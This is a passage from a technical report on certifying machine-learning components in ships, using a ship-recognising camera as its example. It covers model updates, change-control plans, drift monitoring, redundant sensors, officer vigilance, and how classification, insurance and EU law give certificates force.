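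The expiry date is less of a safeguard than it seems. DNV states in the Kongsberg certificate that the date applies to the certificate, not to the approval of installed equipment. When the certificate expires, the maker needs a new one to keep selling the product as type approved, but units already at sea are unaffected. This is sensible for a pump controller, whose design doesn't get worse with time. For a camera it leaves a gap, because changing conditions affect the installed units, which the expiry date doesn't cover.

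DNV's *Type Approval Certificate* (2026) for BASSnet Neo, a program for planning the maintenance of ships' machinery, is valid until April 2031. DNV evaluated version 3.1.0, but the certificate covers all versions numbered 3.x and 4.x. Every two years DNV reviews the documents, including a log of the changes since the last review. The maker must tell DNV about any change that affects the functional requirements and about any upgrade to another major version, and either may require a new approval.

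DNV can cover many versions with one test because the requirements are separate functions. Changing the layout of a report, for example, does not change the list of machinery due for maintenance. Retraining a camera's network may change every parameter, but these rules would not require a new test, because the functional requirement, to find ships, stays the same and the maker may call the new version 3.2. The Indian Register of Shipping's *Guidelines on Certification of Software for Computer Based Control Systems* (2019) define a major revision by whether the change affects functioning. That is a better test for a network than its version number. Under it, a society would have to treat every retraining as major unless the maker could show otherwise.

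When launching its recommended practices for AI, DNV (2023) suggested that conventional certificates, valid for three to five years, don't suit AI because they "could be invalidated with each collected data point". This objection, like DNV's comparison with rubber stamps, applies only to models that keep learning in service.

Those models also raise a problem beyond the validity date. If a hundred ships carry cameras that keep learning, each camera learns from the traffic its own ship meets. After a month there are a hundred different models, none of which the society tested, so the approval no longer describes any unit at sea. DNV's remedy is to repeat the assurance at least as often as the system changes. A frozen model updated twice a year would need at least two assessments a year, which a society could manage.

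### Adding sea marks to a ship recogniser

IACS requires an impact analysis for any software change. The supplier then tests the change before installing it, as far as practicable. Once the new version is on board, the crew or the supplier verifies that the improvement works and runs a regression test to check that the change hasn't harmed anything it wasn't expected to affect. ABS offers a similar optional notation under its *Guide for Integrated Software Quality Management*, for which it verifies the software at installation and then monitors its consistency whenever the software or hardware changes.

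For ordinary software, the impact analysis saves most of the work of reapproval. For example, an engineer who rewrites an alarm message can show that the code for starting the pump is untouched. But each time a network is retrained, the engineer has to conclude that the change may have affected everything.

Koch and colleagues give the example of a maker who wants the ship-recognising camera to recognise sea marks, such as buoys, as well. The frozen model can't learn a new kind of object, so the maker has to replace it. The authority must then test the new model on sea marks and on everything the old model could do. Networks trained on something new often lose some of their earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The maker can reduce the loss by including the old ship pictures in the new training, but only a test can show whether that was enough.

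The test also becomes more complicated. The old camera had two possible answers for a picture, ship or no ship, and could make two kinds of error. With three answers (ship, sea mark or neither), there are six kinds of error. The worst is probably labelling a ship as a buoy, because the officer expects a buoy to stay where it is. The maker's acceptance criteria have to specify whether this counts as a missed ship. The bearing module now also receives boxes around buoys and passes them on to other equipment, which may treat them as vessels.

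So before the maker gets credit for detecting buoys, it has to repeat the 295 encounters with ships, using pictures that neither model has seen. The authority should run both models on the same encounters, because a lower total of missed ships can hide new failures. Suppose the old model misses 10 ships in 1,000 and the new one misses 8. The new model may have found eight of the ten ships that the old one missed, but missed six that the old one found. If all six were at anchor, the new model is better overall but worse at detecting anchored ships.

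The maker could reduce retesting by leaving the ship network frozen and adding a second network for sea marks. The authority would test the second network on its own and could keep its test results for the first. It would also have to check what happens when both networks detect the same object, and whether one processor can run both within the 67 milliseconds available per picture at 15 pictures a second.

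IACS requires that it be possible to return to the previous version, which is technically easy with a model because the old file still exists. But if the maker retrained the network because it was missing small boats, restoring the old version also restores that weakness. The crew needs to know about it at that point, for example through a temporary limit on using the camera near fishing grounds.

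### Freezing the model or agreeing on changes in advance

Koch and colleagues accept only frozen models for certification. They argue that the performance of any other model may change afterwards, which would make the certificate meaningless. Under their procedure a maker can still improve its product, but after each software change the authority decides whether a simplified check is enough or a new audit is needed. This is the safest arrangement, but because a new audit is expensive, a maker that knows its camera misses pale hulls against a low sun may postpone the correction.

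Under Bureau Veritas's rule, a system should go through a new approval if an update changes its operational context, meaning its concept of operations, operational envelope or operational design domain. Adding sea marks would change the tasks in the concept of operations, so the maker would have to apply again.

The rule is weaker when the model changes but its context doesn't. In an example maintenance report from Bureau Veritas, a deployer installs a new object-detection model to detect small vessels better at night and in moderate fog. Night and fog were already within the system's operational envelope, so the rule wouldn't require a new approval, even though the new model might be worse than the old one at detecting large ships by day.

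Bureau Veritas does require other checks in such a case. Every update should repeat all the stages of development, and the maintenance report should contain a new evaluation, validation and risk assessment. But the provider and the deployer do this work, and the society may see the results only afterwards. A change in a learned component's parameters should be a reason to inform the society, whether or not the context has changed.

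The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allows a maker to agree changes with it before making them. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker submits a plan with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those modifications without applying again for each one.

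Congress added the arrangement to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, according to the 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance. The maker must set the acceptance criteria in advance. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. The 2024 edition covered both updates that people review and updates that software installs automatically.

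According to a draft of the FDA's guidance for all devices, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". For the ship camera, one such modification might be to retrain the same network with more pictures of pale hulls against a low sun. The plan would specify the number of new encounters in each kind of light, the pass mark, and what the maker does if the new version fails. Adding sea marks would need a separate entry in the plan with its own tests, or a new application.

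*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve under such a plan. The device is software for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, without invasive procedures. The retrained version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and compared the new version with the previous one in subgroups of patients to confirm that it was no worse in any of them.

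Fibresolve's developers were right to test each version against both a fixed target and the previous version. If each version only has to be almost as good as the last, small losses can accumulate. With a tolerance of one percentage point per update, a camera that started at 97% could fall to 92% after five updates without failing a comparison. A fixed target prevents this, while the comparison with the previous version reveals losses that an overall target would hide.

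Repeated attempts are a bigger problem under a plan than in module K's audit, because the maker runs the tests and nobody else sees the failures. If the maker uses the same test pictures for every update, it will also gradually select models that happen to suit those pictures. A society could hold the test data and run the tests itself, testing each new version once and logging every attempt. This would take days rather than the months needed for a full approval.

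Few makers have used the option so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 such devices in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a change plan. More than half of the 28 were in radiology, where the software looks for something in an image, much as the ship camera does. Radiology is therefore the best place for a society to look for examples of a plan.

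These approaches can be combined. The model stays frozen between updates, a plan covers narrow retraining for the same task, and anything that changes the task or the operating conditions needs a new approval. A society would have to assess the maker's testing methods as closely as it assesses the camera, because it would be approving versions that don't exist yet.

### Why a survey finds corrosion but not drift

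Class surveys work because steel deteriorates slowly and in ways surveyors can detect. If a plate loses 0.2 mm of thickness a year and the owner must replace it once it has lost 3 mm, it will last 15 years. Surveyors can measure the loss at the renewal surveys in years 5 and 10 and predict when the owner will need a new plate. The annual surveys in between catch cracks and other damage that develops faster.

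A frozen model has nothing comparable to measure. After ten years at sea, its parameters have the same hash as on the first day, so a surveyor who checks the hash will correctly find the software unaltered. Drift comes from changes in the ship's surroundings, which can happen overnight when the owner moves the ship to another route.

Koch and colleagues distinguish several forms of this drift. To tell them apart, let x be a picture and y its correct answer. The probability of x and y occurring together is p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) is how often the camera records such a picture and p(y | x) is how likely y is to be the correct answer for that picture.

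In the simplest form, p(x) changes. For example, the ship starts sailing towards a low sun every evening, or it meets more ships with tall sails fitted to save fuel. Each picture still means the same thing, but more of the pictures the camera takes are hard to interpret.

In another form, p(y | x) changes, so the same picture requires a different answer. For example, a ship entering a European harbour keeps red buoys on its left, while in the Americas it keeps them on its right. If the maker extended the camera to advise on which side to pass a buoy, a model trained in Hamburg would give the wrong advice in New York, even on a picture that closely resembled its training data.

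People can also change what they count as correct. If a regulator decided that a camera had to report small uncrewed craft as ships, a model trained to ignore such craft would immediately become less accurate, even though the sea and the pictures had not changed.

### Which measurements need the correct answer

Since a survey can't detect drift, somebody has to monitor the system while it runs. Bureau Veritas says the deployer should monitor input quality, output accuracy, whether the system stays within its intended use, and how operators behave with it. The deployer logs these evaluations automatically, documents every significant event and keeps the records long enough for an investigation. It also reports incidents that require a correction to the provider.

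Much of this is feasible, but the deployer has the same difficulty with accuracy as with the error rate in Bureau Veritas's example log, because nobody at sea supplies the correct answers. The possible measurements differ in how much they depend on such answers:

| Measurement | Does it need correct answers? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and version | No | Any change in the surroundings |
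| Delay and share of data received | No | Errors on pictures that arrive on time |
| Brightness, contrast and other features of the pictures | No | A change in what the pictures signify |
| The network's average confidence | No | Ships for which it draws no box |
| Agreement with radar or identification signals | In part | Ships that these also fail to show |
| Miss rate and false-alarm rate | Yes | Conditions that are absent from the labelled sample |

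Average confidence is especially misleading. Suppose the camera draws boxes around 100 ships, 90 of them with a confidence of 95% and 10 difficult ones with 55%. The average is 91%. If drift makes it miss all ten difficult ships, they no longer count towards the average, which rises to 95%. A deployer with a minimum of 80%, as in Bureau Veritas's example log, would conclude that the camera had improved.

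Monitoring the pictures themselves avoids this trap, but the pictures can change without affecting accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports an example with chest X-rays. A monitor of the images and the classifier's outputs detected the shift when Covid-19 patients began to appear, although the classifier's overall performance barely changed. Detection also depended heavily on the number of images. A monitor on a ship's camera would raise the same kind of alarm when the ship entered the Arctic, whether or not the system had become worse at finding ships. The alarm is a good reason to collect correct answers, which are still needed to measure accuracy.

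On board, other instruments provide the closest thing to correct answers. Koch and colleagues suggest testing the bearings against radar or the identification signals that ships transmit, and the deployer can keep making the same comparison in service. Suppose the camera missed 0.4% of ships at approval and the vessel meets 50 a day. The camera should then miss 1.4 a week on average. If the deployer investigates whenever there are five or more misses in a week, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in 70 weeks. If drift raises the miss rate to 2%, the average becomes seven a week, and the deployer has an 83% chance of noticing in the first week, whereas a five-yearly survey could leave the drift undetected for years.

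The comparison covers only the ships that the other instruments detect. International rules require identification transmitters on larger ships and passenger ships, but many fishing boats and yachts have none. Radar detects some of these. If radar and the camera failed independently, the deployer could estimate how many ships both had missed. With 940 ships seen by both, 20 by the camera alone and 30 by radar alone, the estimate is 20 × 30 / 940, or fewer than one. But small wooden boats among waves are hard for both to detect, so the true number could be much higher, and the monitor works least well for the boats that the camera is most likely to miss.

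For those, somebody has to label a sample of pictures. The system could store a few hundred a week, chosen at random rather than by how unsure the network was, and people on shore could mark the ships in them. This gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate for visible ships. The estimate comes days or weeks late, so it is useful for deciding when to retrain a model but can't give an officer an immediate warning.

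Medical regulators have started to ask for such monitoring but haven't settled how to do it. *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on governing AI in health care, notes that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices discusses plans for detecting data drift after a device is on the market. In September 2025 the FDA also asked for public comments on practical ways to measure how such devices perform in real use. Hospitals can often use a biopsy or a later scan to check whether the software was right, whereas a ship's crew may never learn that the software missed a boat if the ship passed it at a safe distance.

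### Auditing again by date or after an event

Koch and colleagues propose that the authority decide at approval when it will audit each component again. Time-based re-audits happen at set intervals and deal with slow drift, such as gradual changes in ship design. Event-based re-audits follow changes to the software, hardware or surroundings. The authority keeps a list of all approved components so it can work out which ones an event affects.

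A time-based re-audit has to use recent pictures from the waters where the cameras are working. If the authority reruns the original test on the same processor, a frozen model will give the same answers and pass again, however much the traffic has changed. Reusing data from earlier approvals saves money when a second maker applies, but it won't reveal drift.

Event-based re-audits depend on somebody reporting the event. A maker knows when it changes a sensor, and the annual survey lets the society check the change records. But the maker may not know that an owner has moved a ship from the Mediterranean to the Baltic, where the winter sun is low and there is ice. Bureau Veritas lists a new operational environment and a significant loss of performance among the reasons for reassessing the risks, and leaves the deployer to specify the triggers and the frequency. A society should make some of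 these triggers compulsory, just as it expects owners to report damage to the hull.

The society should also collect incident logs from all ships that use the same model. A bracket may crack because of one ship's vibration, but if the model on one ship fails to detect a new type of ferry, every copy probably will too. So although a society can often wait to see whether a fault in type-approved hardware recurs, it should warn the other owners about a fault in copied software after the first well-documented case.

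After a change of route, re-auditing a display that has to find 95% of ships takes little more than a day in busy waters, and the officer can keep a normal lookout in the meantime. If a system is allowed to miss only one ship in 10,000, a single vessel would need more than a year to collect the evidence, and its owner may well have changed the route again by then.

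## Fitting approved components into a ship or plant

A miss rate describes the camera alone. Whether a missed ship leads to a collision also depends on the vessel's other equipment and how the shipyard has connected it, so DNV looks at the whole system, not only the AI component.

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows how connections between sound components can cause an accident, even without AI. It left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995 with a satellite navigation receiver and an autopilot that steered by the receiver's positions. Within an hour the antenna cable came loose, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from compass and speed and can't account for wind and current. It marked these positions as invalid, but the autopilot's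 maker had not programmed it to read the mark. The autopilot compared the receiver's positions with its own dead reckoning, but both now relied on the same compass and speed log, so they agreed. About 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran aground off Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

Apart from the loose cable, the receiver and the autopilot worked as designed, but their makers had made different assumptions about what a receiver does when it loses its signal.

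### The systems integrator and the trials on board

In its requirement for computer-based systems, IACS makes one organisation, the systems integrator, responsible for such gaps. This is the shipyard during construction and the owner once the ship is in service, unless either appoints somebody else.

The integrator decides which consequence category each system belongs to on that ship and tells the supplier. It also documents what every system does and how the systems exchange data. After installation, it arranges a system acceptance test, which checks one system while connected to the ship's real machinery. Then it tests all the systems together, including how each responds when another fails. For categories II and III, the classification society approves both test programmes beforehand and sends a surveyor to watch.

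Sometimes a manufacturer can't finish testing before delivery, for instance because the shipyard wants the cabinets early. DNV then issues a "report of incomplete certification" that lists the remaining tests. These may cover failures that ordinary sea trials would not trigger.

On the *Royal Majesty*, a tester could have found the fault by unplugging the antenna and watching the autopilot. A tester can also unplug a camera that uses machine learning to detect ships, or cover its lens, but nobody can make it miss a ship on demand or arrange for fog on the day of the trial.

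IACS's requirement also has two gaps that matter for cameras. Category I systems need neither trial, so an owner could install a ship-recognition display beside the officer without anyone testing it on board. The requirement excludes equipment that SOLAS covers, such as radar, so a collision-avoidance system that connects a camera, a radar and the steering falls under several sets of rules. The integrator should still test it as one system.

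A camera's mounting height can change the background against which its network must recognise a boat. A camera 8 metres above the water sees the top of a 12-metre-high fishing boat against the sky, while a camera 40 metres up a mast sees the whole boat against the waves. If the training pictures were taken from small craft, the network may never have learned to find boats against waves.

### A wind turbine and its site

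The wind industry certifies the product and the installation separately. TÜV NORD's *Provisional Type Certificate* (2023) covers a Siemens Gamesa offshore turbine rated at 14 megawatts, with a rotor 236 metres across. It is based on an average wind speed of 10 metres per second at the hub, 750 hours of ice a year and 24 grid outages a year. It lists the tower and foundation as "out of scope / site specific".

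The certificate does restrict one property of the tower, its natural frequency. TÜV NORD accepted load calculations that hold only if the tower sways at a frequency within 5% of 0.143 hertz, or about once every seven seconds. The lower limit is therefore 0.136 hertz, just above the 0.135 hertz at which the rotor turns at 8.1 revolutions a minute, the top of its rated range. If the two frequencies coincided, each turn of the rotor would push the tower in time with its sway, making it sway further. Soft soil lowers a tower's frequency, so the same turbine on the same tower could be safe at one site and vibrate dangerously at another.

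Project certification covers the installation of a wind turbine at a particular site. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Testing and Certification Regulations* (2026), the certifier evaluates the site conditions, the combined loads and the site-specific design of the turbine and its support structure. It then monitors manufacture, transport, installation and commissioning. The site conditions include wind, soil, terrain and the electrical grid. To assess the loads, UL, a US certifier, models the turbine, support structure and foundation as a single structure.

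TÜV NORD uses its type-certification assessments directly in the project certification. BSH, the German maritime agency for which Koch and colleagues wrote their study, normally requires a type certificate for an offshore turbine and a separate evaluation of the site and support structure.

The two certificates also differ in how long they last. TÜV Rheinland's type certificate lasts five years. Its project certificate has no expiry date, but to keep it, the operator must submit a report every year and the certifier must check operation and maintenance every two and a half years. The project certificate therefore depends on continued checks of the installed equipment, whereas the expiry date of a marine type approval does not.

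A classification society could divide the work in the same way for a camera that detects ships using machine learning. It would measure the camera's miss rate in each condition during type approval, then determine during the project check how often the ship will meet that condition. A camera that misses 1% of ships in clear weather and 41% in fog would miss 5% on a route where 10% of encounters happen in fog, and 13% on a route where 30% do.

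The comparison is limited because a certifier can calculate a turbine's loads in untested winds, but not a camera's miss rate in untested conditions.

### What type approval saves

Even so, approving the component first can save a lot of work. In March 2026 Bureau Veritas (2026) announced a type approval for the software of PrimeServ Assist, a service from the engine maker Everllence that monitors ships' engines and gives advice. The approval counts towards SMART(MH3), a class notation for ships with machinery-health monitoring and support from shore. Bureau Veritas says this saves about 80% of the required verification, validation and documentation, leaving the shipowner only the parts specific to the vessel.

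If checking one ship from scratch took 100 days, checking ten would take 1,000. If 80% of that work could be done once for all ten, the total would be 280 days, with 80 days of shared work and 20 days for each ship.

Bureau Veritas' *Ships Equipped with Smart Systems* (2026), the current rules for the notation, still requires a surveyor to witness the software's functional tests on board. In another test, someone from the company that runs the ship uses the shore interface to show that data arrive from the vessel. If the service relies on experts ashore, the society must approve their employer separately, and the experts' service may not include supplying or installing software updates.

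The 80% is a share of the checks, not of the risk, and it depends on the product. An engine of a given model works in much the same way on every ship, and people decide whether to follow the advice. For a collision-avoidance camera, the mounting height and the traffic differ from ship to ship, so type approval would probably save less of the checking.

### Contracts between suppliers

*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) explains how DNV applied the "assurance contracts" from its recommended practice for AI to an autonomous ferry. The team first tried to build a single safety argument for the ferry's navigation. The argument needed too many steps, and the companies involved did not necessarily want to share all their details with each other.

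The team therefore gave each component a contract K = (A, G), where G is a guarantee and A is the set of assumptions behind it. A component satisfies its contract if G holds whenever A holds. In simplified form, the main contracts were:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour relevant for the location | Data on obstacles and on the ferry itself |
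| Motion planning | It receives data on all obstacles, and the positioning system carries out its commands | A safe distance from obstacles |
| Dynamic positioning | It receives a target position | The ferry moves there |

An assessor can examine each component's contract separately by asking whether the guarantee could fail even if every assumption is true. The assessor also examines each connection by asking whether one component could keep its guarantee while another component's assumption about it is false. This happened on the *Royal Majesty*, where the receiver kept supplying positions, but the autopilot's maker had wrongly assumed that they would always come from satellites.

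Suppose a shipyard plans to fit the ferry with the camera that Koch and colleagues invented. The maker guarantees that the camera will detect 95% of cargo ships in daylight, but the motion planner needs data on all obstacles. The shipyard can see this mismatch by comparing the contracts before anyone installs the camera. The maker can then improve the camera, or the planner's supplier can accept a weaker assumption, perhaps by making the planner keep the ferry slow enough to stop for an obstacle detected late.

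The method also let the team treat the positioning system, which had a good record, as a finished block and concentrate on the new navigation functions. But McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that only someone with strong knowledge of the technology can be sure the list of assumptions is complete, and nobody knows a large neural network that well.

NI692 excludes integration, but Bureau Veritas asks the deployer to test whether the component is compatible with the larger system. The integrator needs more than compatibility if it wants to rely on one component to catch another's mistakes.

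### Two detectors in the same fog

Suppose a ship has two cameras from different makers, and each misses 5% of other ships. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same ship in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of encounters. A safety argument might well include this figure.

But suppose both cameras miss 1% of ships in clear weather, which accounts for 90% of encounters, and 41% in fog, which accounts for the other 10%. Each still misses 5% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, the share of ships that both miss is

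0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69%.

Both cameras miss one ship in 59, nearly seven times the first estimate. Almost all these double misses happen in fog, when both cameras miss one ship in six.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived the general rule for redundant software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. If p is the miss rate in a given condition, the average of p² equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p, which here is 0.25% + 1.44% = 1.69%. The variance is zero only if every condition is equally difficult. A third camera of the same kind reduces the share of ships that all of them miss to 0.69%, but if the cameras missed ships independently, the share would be 0.0125%.

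Using components from different makers doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption of independence for software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

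Neural networks may be worse in this respect. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that networks with different designs made strikingly similar mistakes when trained on the same collection of pictures. Two camera makers may both have started from the same public collection, so the integrator should ask them whether they did.

The integrator should also run both cameras on the same encounters and count the ships that both miss. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in no more than 0.25% of encounters, the integrator needs 1,197 independent encounters without a double miss. If the ship will meet 10% of its traffic in fog, about 120 of those encounters should be in fog.

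### One model on a hundred ships

The same reasoning applies to a fleet. Suppose a hundred ships carry the foggy-weather camera and each meets 50 others a day. The fleet has 5,000 encounters a day, and the cameras miss 250 ships a day on average. If the ships all work in the same waters and those waters are foggy one day in ten, the cameras miss about 50 ships on a clear day and 2,050 on a foggy one. Whoever manages traffic there has to prepare for about 2,050 misses in a day, even though the average is 250.

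One ship's trial may also miss a blind spot because it is too rare. For example, the model might never recognise a new type of uncrewed boat that accounts for one encounter in 10,000. A test of 295 encounters would have a 97% chance of including none of these boats. In service, each ship would meet one every 200 days, and the fleet as a whole would meet one every two days.

When two ships approach each other, either may be able to prevent a collision even if the other does nothing. Fleets that share a model also weaken this safeguard. If both ships rely on the same type of camera in the same fog, the calculation for two detectors applies to the pair, and neither detects the other in about 1.7% of encounters.

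McGeorge and Glomsrud describe a comparable problem with driverless taxis, which have repeatedly obstructed emergency services. A taxi can protect its passengers and other road users but still delay an ambulance. An assessor who considers only the taxi will miss this. Similarly, a classification society that approves ships one at a time may overlook a weakness spread across a fleet.

The society could require owners to introduce each new model version in stages. If five ships receive it first, together they will have 250 encounters a day and meet the unfamiliar boat about once every 40 days. That is slow, but a failure then affects five ships instead of a hundred. The society could also record how many ships in the same waters depend on the same model.

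### Different sensors and a simpler fallback

A second sensor helps most when it fails in different conditions from the first. If a radar that misses 5% of ships in both clear weather and fog replaces one of the two cameras, the share of ships that both sensors miss falls from 1.69% to 0.25%, provided their errors are independent within each kind of weather. The share falls even though the radar is no better than the camera overall. Small wooden boats are again an exception.

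Another remedy is a fallback that doesn't rely on learning. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha describes systems in which a complicated controller normally runs the system and a simple, well-verified one takes over if the system approaches the limits of safe operation. His example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller uses control laws based on those of the older 747.

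A ship could follow a simple rule of slowing down whenever only the radar or only the camera detects something. But if each misses 5% of ships, they will disagree in 9.5% of encounters, almost five times a day, and an owner would soon want to disable the rule. It would be more practical to slow down only when the object is on a collision course.

The certifier also has to check what triggers the fallback. IACS requires local or manual control to compensate for any loss of remote control in categories II and III, and equipment must raise an alarm when it detects a failed data link. Neither measure helps when a model fails without any signal, for example by overlooking a ship. In an example from Bureau Veritas, the system automatically switches to a backup model when the main model fails. Even if something detects the failure and triggers the switch, a backup trained on the same pictures as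 the main model may overlook the same ship.

### The officer as a safeguard

Many safety arguments ultimately rely on a person to notice what the equipment has missed. Geirhos and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that the mistakes of the networks they tested overlapped with people's mistakes little more than chance would predict. An officer looking out of the window may therefore see many of the ships that a camera misses, although fog hinders both.

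Keeping somebody looking is much harder. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, asked people to watch a pointer that moved in steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

People can become less likely to notice automation failures when the automation is consistently reliable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people several tasks in a flight simulation and automated one of them, engine monitoring. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people noticed only 33% of its failures. When it alternated between high and low, they noticed 82%. People who only had to watch the engines noticed nearly all the failures.

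If those percentages applied to an officer backing up a camera that misses 5% of ships, the two together would miss 3.4% in the first case and 0.9% in the second. These figures should not be used in a safety argument, because the volunteers were not ships' officers and watching an engine gauge is different from watching the sea. But they do show why a certifier should not assume that a supervisor will catch almost everything. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* were professionals, and they still trusted the satellite positions for more than a day without properly checking them against another source.

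Bureau Veritas recommends regular training on the system's limitations, human cross-checks of critical outputs and monitoring of how far operators rely on it. These measures address the risk that an officer won't realise in time that the system needs to be overridden. Bureau Veritas's example of a test doesn't address that risk, because it shows only that the override works. Testers interrupt the system and measure how quickly it responds, with an average of 0.78 seconds against a limit of one second.

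A better trial would measure the officer and the equipment together. The tester could remove some ships from the display and record how many the officer reports anyway. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert. The tester should remove ships from the display only in a simulator or with a second officer on watch. The owner could also ask officers to report what they see before they look at the screen, so that the lookout stays independent of the camera.

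The officer also needs enough time to act. In June 2026, ABS and three companies agreed to study a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty during low-risk parts of an ocean voyage, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026). Polaris Shipping, which operates ore carriers of this size, will derive response times from real crews. Two ships approaching head-on, each at 15 knots, close a gap of 3 nautical miles in six minutes. A sleeping officer would have to wake, reach the bridge, understand the situation and turn a heavily loaded ship within that time, so the trials should include alarms in the middle of the night.

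## How law and insurance give a certificate its force

A classification society can insist on such trials because an owner who refuses them may lose the ship's class. The society can't fine the owner or hold the ship in port, but its decision has force because flag states, insurers, port inspectors and charterers have written class into their own laws and contracts. Those laws and contracts contain very little about learned components.

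### What an owner loses with class

A classification society rarely withdraws class immediately. If a surveyor finds a cracked frame, the society normally imposes a condition of class, which requires the owner to repair the frame by a deadline. If the owner misses the deadline, the society suspends class, and under IACS procedures it withdraws class after six months of suspension.

The ship then generally loses its SOLAS certificates too. Under that convention, a port inspector who finds a ship without valid certificates must stop it from sailing until it can leave without endangering the ship or the people on board. Article 10 of the European Union's Regulation 391/2009 requires each recognised society to report suspensions to the Commission and to the states that have authorised it. A suspension for safety reasons also triggers an additional inspection in European ports.

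Hull insurance usually ends too. Under the Institute Time Clauses – Hulls (1995), a standard London form, cover ends automatically when the society suspends or withdraws class, although a ship at sea stays covered until it reaches the next port. If the ship lost class because of damage that the policy covers, the insurance ends only if the ship leaves the next port without the society's approval. The mutual clubs that insure owners against third-party claims have similar rules. Cargo may also cost more to insure, because the usual premium rates apply only to ships classed with an IACS member or, in some trades, a national society.

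Charterers once had weaker protection. In *French v Newgass* (1878), an English court held that describing a ship as "A1" in a charter promised its class on the day of the contract, not for the whole voyage. Modern forms close this gap. Shelltime 4, a common form for hiring tankers, requires the ship to be in class with an IACS member throughout the charter.

These consequences follow from losing class as a whole, and losing an optional notation has much milder ones. The Nordic Marine Insurance Plan, the standard terms in Scandinavia, ends cover on loss of the "main class". If a society withdrew only a ship's notation for autonomous navigation, the hull policy would normally continue. Likewise, if a society has type approved a ship-recognising camera as an optional aid, the owner can switch it off and keep the ship's class, insurance and charter. That is reasonable while an officer is keeping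 a proper lookout. If the camera replaces the officer, its approval should be a condition of main class, so that an owner who lets the approval lapse faces the same consequences as one who leaves a cracked hull frame unrepaired.

### One certificate for many ships

A certificate is also worth more to a manufacturer if many buyers have to accept it. Article 6 of the European Union's Marine Equipment Directive, *Directive 2014/90/EU* (2014), bars EU states from prohibiting the sale or installation of equipment that complies with the directive. *Regulation 2009/391* (EU Monitor) requires recognised societies to accept the directive's certificates for classification. A radar maker with the wheel mark can therefore sell to ships under every EU flag without repeating the tests for each flag or society.

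Marine insurers also rely on the mark. The Swedish Club's *Member Alert* (2026) reminds shipowners that equipment under the directive needs approval and marking before installation. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) decided to add the latest equipment rules to the European Economic Area agreement, which extends them to Norway and its large fleet. A 2004 agreement between the EU and the United States covers part of the equipment list. Elsewhere the maker may need further approvals, such as the British certificate for the voyage data recorder.

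For equipment outside the directive, Regulation 391/2009 requires recognised societies to accept each other's class certificates "in appropriate cases", on the basis of equivalent standards and with the most demanding standard as the reference. The societies coordinate this through an advisory board and a technical committee, according to *EU Recognised Organisations and Mutual Recognition* (2026), a policy paper from the International Union of Marine Insurance (IUMI).

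Mutual recognition could greatly reduce the testing needed for a learned component. If ten societies each required 295 encounters that the camera had never seen, its maker would need 2,950. With mutual recognition, the maker could test once, to the strictest standard. If most societies required a 95% detection rate and one required 97%, that single test would need 99 faultless encounters in each kind of light instead of 59.

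So far the arrangement covers simpler products. According to the European Parliament's *Common rules and standards for ship inspection and survey organisations. Recast*, a 2015 Commission review found that the societies' scheme complied with the regulation but was still limited in scope, and that manufacturers criticised the application process. *EU Recognised Organisations and Mutual Recognition* (2025), from the insurers' association IUMI, recommends limiting the arrangement to products of "proven low safety criticality".

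A learned component would have trouble meeting either condition. Societies have no equivalent standards for cameras that recognise ships, and how critical the camera is depends on whether its output goes to a screen or to the steering. A society that accepted another's certificate without knowing the test data might also accept a camera tested only in the Mediterranean for a ship in the Baltic. Societies could start by recognising each other's test records, while each decides whether the records fit the ship.

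### How the AI Act treats marine equipment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest technical requirements on "high-risk" systems, but it exempts equipment under the Marine Equipment Directive from nearly all of its provisions. The Commission's 2021 proposal took the same approach. Koch and colleagues, who wrote their study while the Act was still a proposal, nevertheless expected its high-risk assessment to apply directly to AI on ships.

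Article 6(1) makes an AI system high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must require third-party assessment. A learned function that finds ships in a radar's data would probably meet the first condition, and the radar meets the second because a notified body must assess it.

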